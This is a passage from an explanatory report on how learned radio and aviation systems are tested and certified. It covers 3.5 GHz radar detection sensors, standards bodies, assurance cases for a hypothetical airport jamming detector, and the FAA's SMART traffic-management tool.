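None of the five networks reached 99%, even at its own sensor. The network from sensor 3 was among the most accurate at its own sensor and the least accurate at the others. The network from sensor 4 did best at other sensors, but partly because it raised so many alarms. If a third of its test recordings contained an overlap, as in the full dataset, it gave false alarms on about 19% of the recordings without one. A certification test that counted only detections would favour this network.

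Khan and colleagues then trained most of a network jointly across the sensors, while each sensor kept its own final layers. Detection rose to about 99% at all five sensors. Each had trained on its own data, so the result doesn't show how well the system would work at a sixth site. The design also complicates certification, because every sensor would contain a slightly different model and a laboratory normally tests only one.

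### Government recordings from the band

Real recordings could provide a harder test. Sanders and Schumann (2026) presented a collection of them in August 2026, in *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification*. The National Advanced Spectrum and Communications Test Network (NASCTN), a group of US agencies that tests spectrum sharing, has recorded more than 20 sensor-years of activity around Norfolk, San Diego and Boulder, using sensors separate from the commercial ones. The agencies add data weekly and give access to companies and researchers with a stake in the band.

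Each sensor records a 10 MHz channel for four seconds and returns to it about 90 seconds later, so it monitors each channel about 4% of the time. It then reduces the recording more than ten-thousandfold, to summaries such as the average and peak power at each frequency. These summaries are practical for studying years of activity but less useful for testing a detector that works on the raw signal, because they omit most of the pulse detail.

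Sanders and Schumann demonstrated two classifiers on the data. The simple one compares the peak and average power with the median, because occasional strong pulses raise the peak far more than the median. The other, a set of decision trees, learned to separate noise from commercial signals. Its training data labeled recordings from the Boulder sensor as noise if they came from just below the shared band and as commercial signals if they came from inside it. This makes it easy to label years of data, but the model could learn to separate the two groups by something other the signals themselves, such as any slight difference in how the sensor's filter responds at the two sets of frequencies. Some of the recordings labeled as commercial signals may also contain only noise.

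The presentation shows maps of the learned classifier's output at Boulder and on the East Coast, but no error rates. Measuring those requires knowing which signals were actually transmitted. NASCTN's *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (2022) proposed that a Navy ship switch its radar on and off on a known schedule while the agencies counted the commercial sensors' correct reports, misses and false alarms. Sanders and Schumann say the project has since measured how the band's commercial users clear their channels during coordinated trials with federal systems in Norfolk and San Diego. They don't give detection or false-alarm rates for the commercial sensors.

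### The questions at ISART 2026

The presentation was part of ISART, a spectrum conference that NTIA-ITS organises. On the same day, specialists from NIST, Qualcomm and two universities discussed how to compare learned radio methods with classical ones. Their slides, NTIA's *Evaluation Frameworks for ML vs. Classical Radio Solutions* (2026), contain questions but no conclusions. The table compares five needs from the slides with what already exists at 3.5 GHz.

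| Need | Question for the panel | Nearest equivalent at 3.5 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Shared datasets | Which data and descriptions of data need a common standard? | The NASCTN recordings |
| Test harness | How can results be reproducible without developers tuning models to the benchmark? | The laboratory's pulse generator, which applicants can obtain |
| System-level measures | Which measures belong in a standard? | How quickly commercial transmitters clear a channel |
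| Field monitoring | How should operators watch a black-box radio after deployment? | Independent sensors and trials with federal radars |
| Fallback triggers | What should start recovery or a return to the classical method? | A failed sensor, after which the controller must assume that a radar is present |

Sharing the pulse generator as a benchmark lets any laboratory repeat the test, but it also lets a developer fit a model to it. One compromise would be to publish the generator and keep some recordings of real radars secret for the final test. The Navy might object even to that, since recordings can reveal how its radars work. Later in the conference, the organisers of NTIA's *Data Sharing Workshop* (2026) asked participants what stops them sharing data and what would make them trust data from others.

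Fallback at 3.5 GHz protects the radar but can take channels away from other users. In July, as Tropical Storm Bertha threatened the coast, Federated Wireless, which runs sensors and a controller, asked the FCC to waive the detection requirement in areas where the storm might disable sensors (FCC, 2026). Without a waiver, commercial networks there could have lost channels when people needed them for emergencies. The trigger for a fallback therefore has to take into account the danger to other users as well as the safety of the one it protects.

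The panel's last exercise was to choose between learned, classical and hybrid methods for tasks such as radio fingerprinting, and to name the condition that would reverse the choice. It is worth asking any supplier what condition would reverse their choice of method. For the neural receiver that Elnashar tested, one such condition would be a phone that sends a third pilot symbol.

### Standards for mobile networks

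Release 19 of the 3GPP mobile-network standards, from 2025, is the first to support learned functions on the radio link between phones and base stations, for tasks such as predicting the best beam and locating a phone. It provides ways to switch a learned function on and off, monitor its performance and return to a conventional method. A separate 3GPP specification, TS 28.105, covers how operators manage models through training, testing, deployment and use.

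The other standards bodies deal with different parts of the job:

- The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for networks with equipment from several suppliers, describes a workflow in which operators train and test every model before it goes into a live network, then monitor it and retrain or remove it if necessary.
- The ITU's recommendation Y.3172 includes a "sandbox", an isolated copy of part of the network where operators can try out a model before it affects users.
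- ETSI's EN 304 223 sets basic security requirements for AI, including testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

These documents mostly specify procedures and the messages that equipment exchanges. They allow a failing model to be turned off, but leave much of the decision about when to do so to suppliers and operators. In Kumar's simulations, a late command to fall back lost most of the benefit, which suggests that the timing matters.

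3GPP does set numerical requirements for conventional performance. A typical test requires a receiver to deliver at least 70% of the maximum data rate at a stated signal level, over a simulated radio path. Like the radar test, this treats the receiver as a black box. It would reveal a failure that occurs with three pilots only if one of the test cases used three.

Operators therefore need tests of their own. NTIA's *AI RAN for 6G* (2026) summarises an NTIA-ITS meeting held in February 2026. There, the British test centre SONIC Labs said that standards bodies still needed to develop frameworks for validating and testing AI. Viavi, which sells test equipment, showed how to check whether training data match the task and whether live data have drifted enough to justify retraining. It also distinguished white-box tests, in which the tester knows the model's design and training, from black-box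 tests, in which the tester must choose cases without that knowledge. An operator that buys a receiver will often have to rely on black-box tests. Keysight, another equipment maker, recommended testing in a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the operator's network. A twin can expose only the problems that it reproduces, and both companies have a commercial interest in the methods they presented.

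### What Ofcom, the FCC and the EU require

Ofcom, the British regulator, and the FCC have so far focused more on using AI to manage spectrum than on certifying AI. Analysys Mason's *Improved management of shared spectrum* describes two Ofcom discussion papers on flexible sharing and an FCC inquiry, all from 2023, on whether machine learning could help different users share a band. The consultancy doubted that machine learning would transform spectrum management in general, partly because companies that invest in networks want assured access to their channels.

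Ofcom's 2025 strategy for AI describes its rules as largely technology-neutral, so companies can generally use AI without asking the regulator's permission. *Artificial Intelligence for Spectrum Management* (Smith Institute and Spectrivity, 2025), commissioned by an industry forum, recommends that Ofcom itself use AI to review licence applications, flag suspicious transmissions and predict interference, with validated systems and human oversight.

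The FCC's approvals at 3.5 GHz still depend on measured performance and a declared configuration. Its officials know that this may not be enough. NTIA's *ISART 2026* (2026), the programme for the August conference, includes a discussion between FCC and NTIA leaders about how regulatory processes designed for predictable, repeatable software must change for systems whose updates and decisions are hard to understand.

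The European Union's AI Act goes further, but probably covers few radio functions. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes public mobile networks. Under the law's preamble, such components directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself, but aren't needed for the system to function. Fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres are one example. A network that uses a neural receiver needs it to function, so the receiver would probably fall outside this category, even though its failure could cut off an emergency call. The preamble also excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

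Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use sufficiently representative data, keep logs and technical records, and allow for human oversight. They must also achieve "appropriate" accuracy and robustness and declare the accuracy figures to users. The supplier proposes these figures, as in EASA's guidance. For critical infrastructure, the supplier also checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

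For critical infrastructure, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components inside regulated products, such as radio equipment that needs outside assessment, the amendments moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### How do the targets compare with navigation?

The radar sensors have the clearest numerical target among these radio systems, and it looks far less strict than the one for a Category I landing.

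| | 3.5 GHz radar sensor | Category I approach |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed failures | 1 in 100 radars at the detection threshold | 1 in 5 million approaches |
| Time allowed for a warning | 60 seconds | 6 seconds |
| False alarms or interruptions | No strict limit | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
| Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | 300 | 15 million |

The first row exaggerates the difference. The sensor's figure applies only when a radar is present, whereas the landing figure also includes the chance that a fault occurs. If a landing camera has a dangerous fault once in 10,000 approaches, a monitor that misses one fault in 500 would meet the Category I limit. It is therefore fairer to compare missing one radar in 100 with missing one fault in 500. However, a radar may come within range of a sensor every day. If radars came within range 200 times a year, all at the threshold, a sensor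 that just met its target would miss two of those visits.

A sensor that misses a ship's radar can usually detect it later, because the signal grows stronger as the ship approaches. A pilot close to the runway may have no second chance, which justifies a much stricter limit. But a ship may also switch its radar on only when it is near the shore or in port. The sensor then suddenly receives pulses up to billions of times stronger than the threshold, which can overload it. The 2018 procedure includes only 25 trials with such strong pulses, which Sanders and colleagues say is too few to demonstrate 99% detection.

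## How can the evidence be combined into a decision to rely on a system?

An operator deciding whether to rely on a learned model may have test scores, a few proofs, a runtime monitor and some operating experience. An *assurance case* combines such evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers divide this overall claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. They then look for *defeaters*, reasons the argument might be wrong.

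Suppose a learned detector warns an airport's tower of interference with satellite navigation. Pilot reports of jamming that the detector missed would count directly against the claim that it is reliable. The evidence for that claim may also be faulty, perhaps because staff mislabelled some of the test recordings. Or the evidence may be accurate but irrelevant, because the tests used a different antenna from the one at the airport. Engineers can easily overlook this mismatch because every number in the file is correct.

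### A claim for an airport detector

Suppose the detector uses a fixed antenna at the airport and classifies one recording a second. With invented but plausible numbers, the top claim might read:

> Version 3 of the detector, with the installed antenna and amplifier, warns the tower within 10 seconds when jamming is strong enough to disrupt satellite-guided approaches at this airport. It misses at most 5% of such events and gives at most one false warning a week. Controllers treat its warnings as advice.

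The operational design domain covers this airport, this hardware, the GPS and Galileo frequencies, and any weather in which the airport stays open. It excludes spoofing, which would need separate evidence. The tower's display can therefore show "no jamming detected" but not "satellite navigation normal".

The tolerable rates of missed events and false warnings depend on their consequences. If the airport has 100 such events a year, missing five would be tolerable because crews would still have the protection they have today, from their receivers' own checks and the instrument landing system (ILS). A false warning may delay flights, and controllers would learn to ignore the detector if false warnings were frequent. A limit of one false warning a week is strict, because the detector classifies 604,800 recordings in that time. If it mislabelled one clean recording in 1,000 and each mistake set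 off a warning, the tower would get about 600 false warnings a week.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers can use the warning | Drills in which they redirect aircraft after a warning | They treat silence as proof that satellite navigation works |
| The declared domain matches the airport | A survey of hardware, reflections and nearby transmitters | A new hangar changes the reflections |
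| The data cover the domain | Counts of recordings by jammer type, signal strength and amplifier setting | Every recording came through one receiver |
| Misses and false warnings stay within the limits | Test transmissions and 12 weeks of ordinary operation | The reference monitor misses the same events |
| Warnings arrive within 10 seconds | Timed tests of the whole chain, with and without a failed link | The main and backup links share a cable |
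| Aircraft stay safe when the detector misses an event | A safety assessment of the remaining safeguards | The ILS is out of service |

If the detector catches 59 independent events in a row, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such events. If it misses one, the same conclusion requires 93 events. Fifty-nine visits by the same lorry with the same jammer would be much weaker evidence than 59 different jammers, because the visits are not independent. Up to six false warnings in 12 weeks would still support a rate below one a week.

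The top claim holds only if all six sub-claims are true. If each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 74%. More documentation for each sub-claim raises that figure slowly. Adding a safeguard that doesn't depend on the same sub-claims often helps more. For example, a conventional power monitor beside the learned detector would catch strong jamming even if the detector's training data had a gap.

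### Methods for building the argument

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of the case that concerns the learned model. It has six stages:

1. Engineers describe the system and its environment, and identify the safety requirements that the model must help to meet.
2. They turn these into requirements for the model's performance and robustness, such as a maximum miss rate at a given signal strength.
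3. They specify and collect the data, and justify their choices.
4. They train candidate models, select one and record why.
5. They verify it with data that its developers haven't used.
6. They install it and test the whole system, including how it handles the model's errors.

For each stage, AMLAS provides a template argument that engineers complete with their own claims and evidence. If they find a problem at a later stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. For instance, if the airport detector misses weak jammers during verification, the engineers may need more recordings or a narrower requirement. But AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, so it can't determine whether a 5% miss rate is low enough.

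NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) compiled a more detailed list of evidence for aircraft in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. They define evidence as a product of development, such as a dataset or test log, together with a statement about it that someone can verify. A folder of recordings could therefore count as evidence only with a statement the operator can check, such as "These recordings include every amplifier setting in the declared domain."

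Their minimum list covers the system and its operating context, the requirements, the data, the model's performance, its architecture, and the verification of each. The list is mainly for networks that are trained offline on labelled data and don't change in service. Agogino and colleagues also recommend assessing whole scenarios. For the airport, one scenario might be a jammer in a passing car while three aircraft are on approach. Engineers would set a safety measure for each scenario and check that the combined results meet the overall target.

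This helps with the difficulty, noted by Agogino and colleagues, of translating ordinary measures of model performance into safety objectives. For example, the detector's error rate per recording is a poor guide to how many events it will miss unless engineers also know how long events last and how many detections trigger a warning. The NASA team leaves open how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger.

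A third method, *overarching properties*, comes from a working group that included NASA and the FAA. It replaces a long list of required activities with three properties. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what people need. *Correctness* means that the system does what the specification requires under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the system that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect. Applicants can propose their own arguments that a system has each property.

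Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, tried this on ADIMA, an experimental system that identifies devices connected to an aircraft's shared computers by how their voltage varies with current. They used coloured LEDs as test devices. Mistaking one colour for another would have no effect on safety. But mistaking another device for an LED and running it as a light could start a fire, which they classed as catastrophic. A single accuracy figure would count both mistakes equally.

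Luettig and colleagues also applied EASA's process to ADIMA and met key objectives, though many objectives didn't apply because EASA wrote them for systems that work with people. Using the overarching properties, they still found several defeaters in the learned parts. A developer can therefore follow a recognised process and still have serious gaps in the argument. This supports searching for defeaters alongside using a process checklist, though one small case study can't show which method finds more faults in general.

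### The strongest defeater

The most serious objection to the airport detector is that it may have learned how one receiver responds to the jammers in the tests. When Heublein and colleagues moved their four-antenna classifier between test areas in Norway, its accuracy fell from over 99% to below 5%. Classifying the type of interference is harder than detecting that something is wrong, but even a much smaller fall would break the airport detector's 5% limit.

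The operator can test this objection. Before training starts, an independent laboratory sets aside all recordings of some jammer types and all recordings from one receiver. After training, the laboratory tests the detector on these recordings. It also replaces the amplifier at the airport and, with permission, transmits from a jammer that the developer has never seen. If the detector misses 20% of the unfamiliar jammers, the operator can narrow the claim, retrain the model or rely on the power monitor for those jammers.

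Passing these tests would weaken the objection but not remove it, because the tests can't include recordings of a jammer that doesn't exist yet. The assurance case should record the remaining doubt and explain why the operator accepts it. For an advisory detector, the reason could be that the power monitor, pilots' reports and aircraft receivers will catch many of the events it misses.

### If the detector switches navigation sources itself

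Now suppose the detector can switch equipped aircraft from satellite guidance to the ILS without approval from a controller or pilot, and the aircraft rely on it to do so. Suppose also that one approach in 10,000 encounters interference that would push the position error past the alert limit without the receiver detecting it. As with the landing camera's monitor, the detector may then miss at most one in 500 of these events to meet the Category I limit.

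| | Advice to controllers | Automatic switching |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tolerable miss rate | 1 in 20 | 1 in 500 |
| Events needed without a miss | 59 | about 1,500 |
| Most frequent tolerable false warning | 1 a week | 1 every 22 days |

At 300 approaches a day, the airport would see about 11 such events a year, so collecting 1,500 would take well over a century. A separate check against the aircraft's inertial sensors would reduce the number needed. If that check caught 19 of every 20 events the detector missed, the detector could miss one in 25, and 75 events without a miss would be enough. The engineers would then need evidence that the inertial check works on the events the detector misses.

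The limit on false warnings comes from ICAO's continuity requirement, which allows eight interruptions in a million 15-second periods. One false warning every 22 days would leave no allowance for other faults. Automatic switching could also let an attacker with a weak jammer set off the detector and force every equipped aircraft to change guidance at once, whereas a controller could spread out the changes.

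### Shadow operation, advice and limited authority

Operators can collect much of the evidence before anyone depends on the detector. In *shadow operation*, the detector processes live signals but only engineers see its warnings. Controllers then receive its warnings as advice, and later the detector might be allowed to act in restricted circumstances. Operators should set the criteria for each step in advance.

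| Stage | Move on when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The detector catches 59 of 59 events, or 92 of 93, with at most six false warnings in 12 weeks | Another monitor reveals a kind of jamming that it repeatedly misses |
| Advice, which controllers check with pilots | It meets the same limits for a year, including after a hardware replacement, and drills go well | It misses four of 25 events, or controllers stop checking its warnings |
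| Authority to switch when an inertial check agrees and the ILS works | Wider authority needs a new assurance case | It removes good guidance close to the ground, or a dangerous event gets past both checks |

At 100 events a year, ordinary operation would supply 59 events in about seven months. Authorised test transmissions could shorten this. The engineers also need an independent way to learn of events, such as a second monitor or a drop in the navigation quality reported in passing aircraft's broadcasts. Without one, they would never find out about most of the misses.

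A detector that only just met the 5% limit would miss four or more of 25 events about 3% of the time, so four misses are a good reason to stop. A single miss can be enough if it shows that the argument for relying on the detector has failed, as when a new amplifier hides the feature the detector uses to recognize a jammer.

A bad detector can pass a test by chance if its developers are allowed to repeat the test. A detector that misses 5% of events has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row. If its developers may restart the test ten times without changing anything, the chance that it passes at least once rises to about 40%. The operator should therefore limit the number of attempts and include the results of failed ones in the assurance case.

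Retraining changes the model's parameters, so the operator has to re-examine the sub-claims about data and error rates. The evidence about the warning display, the communication links and the other safeguards usually still applies. Engineers can start by running the new version on stored recordings of earlier events, provided the developers haven't used them for training. They can then run the old and new versions side by side and investigate every disagreement. In four weeks, the two versions would classify about 2.4 million recordings, but only about eight jamming events would occur. The comparison would be a good check for new false warnings, but eight events are too few to check well for new misses, so the new version would still need test transmissions before it replaced the old one.

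A new antenna or amplifier should lead to the same checks, even though the software stays the same, and so should a change to the warning threshold. If a fault forces an urgent update, the operator can return the detector to shadow operation and go back to pilots' reports until the checks are complete.

### The FAA's SMART tool

The FAA has introduced SMART, a tool for much lower-risk work, in stages. SMART predicts congestion from about 200 data streams and recommends routes and departure times. The FAA began using it around three Washington-area airports on 21 September 2026 and expanded it to all 22 of the country's en route control centres on 10 November.

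According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists review the SMART tool's analysis and send recommendations to the national command centre, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Phillip Buckendorf, head of the tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence, also says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision." Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, called the tool essentially "dumb AI".

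Limiting a system to recommendations that staff review is a reasonable start to a safety argument, because a bad recommendation has to get past several people and still wouldn't direct an aircraft. But those people have to recognise that it is bad. A mistaken forecast drawn from 200 data streams may look plausible, and acting on it could send more traffic into a sector than its controllers can comfortably handle. Useful evidence would include how often staff reject recommendations, how often they are right to do so, and how controllers' workload changes.

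In a letter dated 9 October, soon after SMART's launch, more than two dozen lawmakers urged the FAA to suspend it. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* quotes their complaint that "we have not seen any safety evaluation and testing reports". According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, they also asked how the tool would perform in severe weather or during equipment outages, what standards it had to meet before expansion, and who would be accountable if a recommendation contributed to an accident. An assurance case should give an operator the answers to all of these questions.

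The letter also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation, which would have run until about 20 December. In a second letter, on 24 November, 24 House Democrats objected that the FAA had expanded SMART after only 50 days, which is consistent with the dates. However, MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told a House hearing on 1 December that validation with airlines was continuing. So the FAA hasn't ended the evaluation early, but it expanded the tool without waiting for the full results. Bedford said airlines and others had asked to try SMART on more routes.

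When a member of Congress pressed FAA administrator Bedford for the benchmarks that showed SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none and pointed instead to a safety officer working on the project and to the tool's separation from controllers' systems. Officials have also said that testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion (Davis, 2026, *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*). Lawmakers wrote in November that they had still received no substantive proof that the tool had been properly validated.

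The results the FAA has announced concern efficiency. SMART helped reroute 180 flights between September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Even if none of the reroutes caused a safety problem, 180 trials can only support an upper limit of about 1.7% on the rate of such problems. The reroutes also all came from one region in autumn, so they provide little evidence about how SMART would perform in a winter storm in Chicago.

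Frontline staff are well placed to find defeaters, but the controllers' union said at the launch that it had played no part in SMART's design, testing or introduction, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the November letter also mentioned reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. If those reports are true, the FAA may be discouraging the people most likely to notice a problem.

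### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after SMART's expansion, a communications failure led the FAA to halt departures across the United States for several hours. The FAA and Air Space Intelligence say SMART wasn't the cause, and the FAA says the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The evidence so far points to network equipment.

Bedford gave the most detailed explanation at the 1 December hearing. He said a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, without knowing that the main fibre line had a fault. The technician forced the configuration through, and a flood of signals spread over a backup copper line (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made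 worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. L3Harris would benefit from blaming someone else's software, but its explanation doesn't involve SMART either.

FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* shows that these findings are still preliminary. On 2 December, Duffy requested an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

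Like the leap-year program, the network had a long record of success that did not cover an important condition. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* quotes Duffy as saying that L3Harris had done this kind of work "thousands of times". In El Dorado, a hidden fault combined with a new router and an old backup line, and 17 of the 22 centres became unstable. The airport detector has a similar weakness because it also sends its warnings over a network. Its engineers should test what happens when traffic floods that network, as well as when someone cuts a cable.

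### Confirmation bias and excessive caution

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

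That example is strong evidence against letting a developer write and judge its own case, but weaker evidence against assurance cases in general, since engineers can also assume the system is safe when they complete a checklist. The airport could pay a separate team to find defeaters, give it access to the model and data, and let it choose some of the tests. It could also publish the criteria for rejection before testing starts. These measures would make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result, though they wouldn't remove the bias.

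Demanding too much evidence can also do harm, by keeping out systems that are safer than present practice. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation made this argument about self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of their scenarios, allowing cars that were slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

The same could be true at the airport. Suppose pilots' reports alert the tower to 60 of the 100 jamming events a year. A detector that missed 20% of all events would fail the 5% limit, but if its misses were independent of the pilots', it would catch 32 of the 40 events they missed. Rejecting it would leave the tower unaware of 40 events a year instead of eight.

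This benefit depends on pilots continuing to report interference and controllers continuing to ask about it. If they came to rely on the detector alone, the tower would miss 20 events a year while the detector worked normally, compared with 40 under present practice. If a new amplifier then made the detector miss 90% of events, the tower would miss 90 a year. Relying on the detector alone would be worse than present practice if the detector were in that condition more than about 29% of the time. An operator can therefore accept a less certain model as an adviser if the old safeguard keeps working, but has a much stronger case for demanding more evidence if the model will replace that safeguard.
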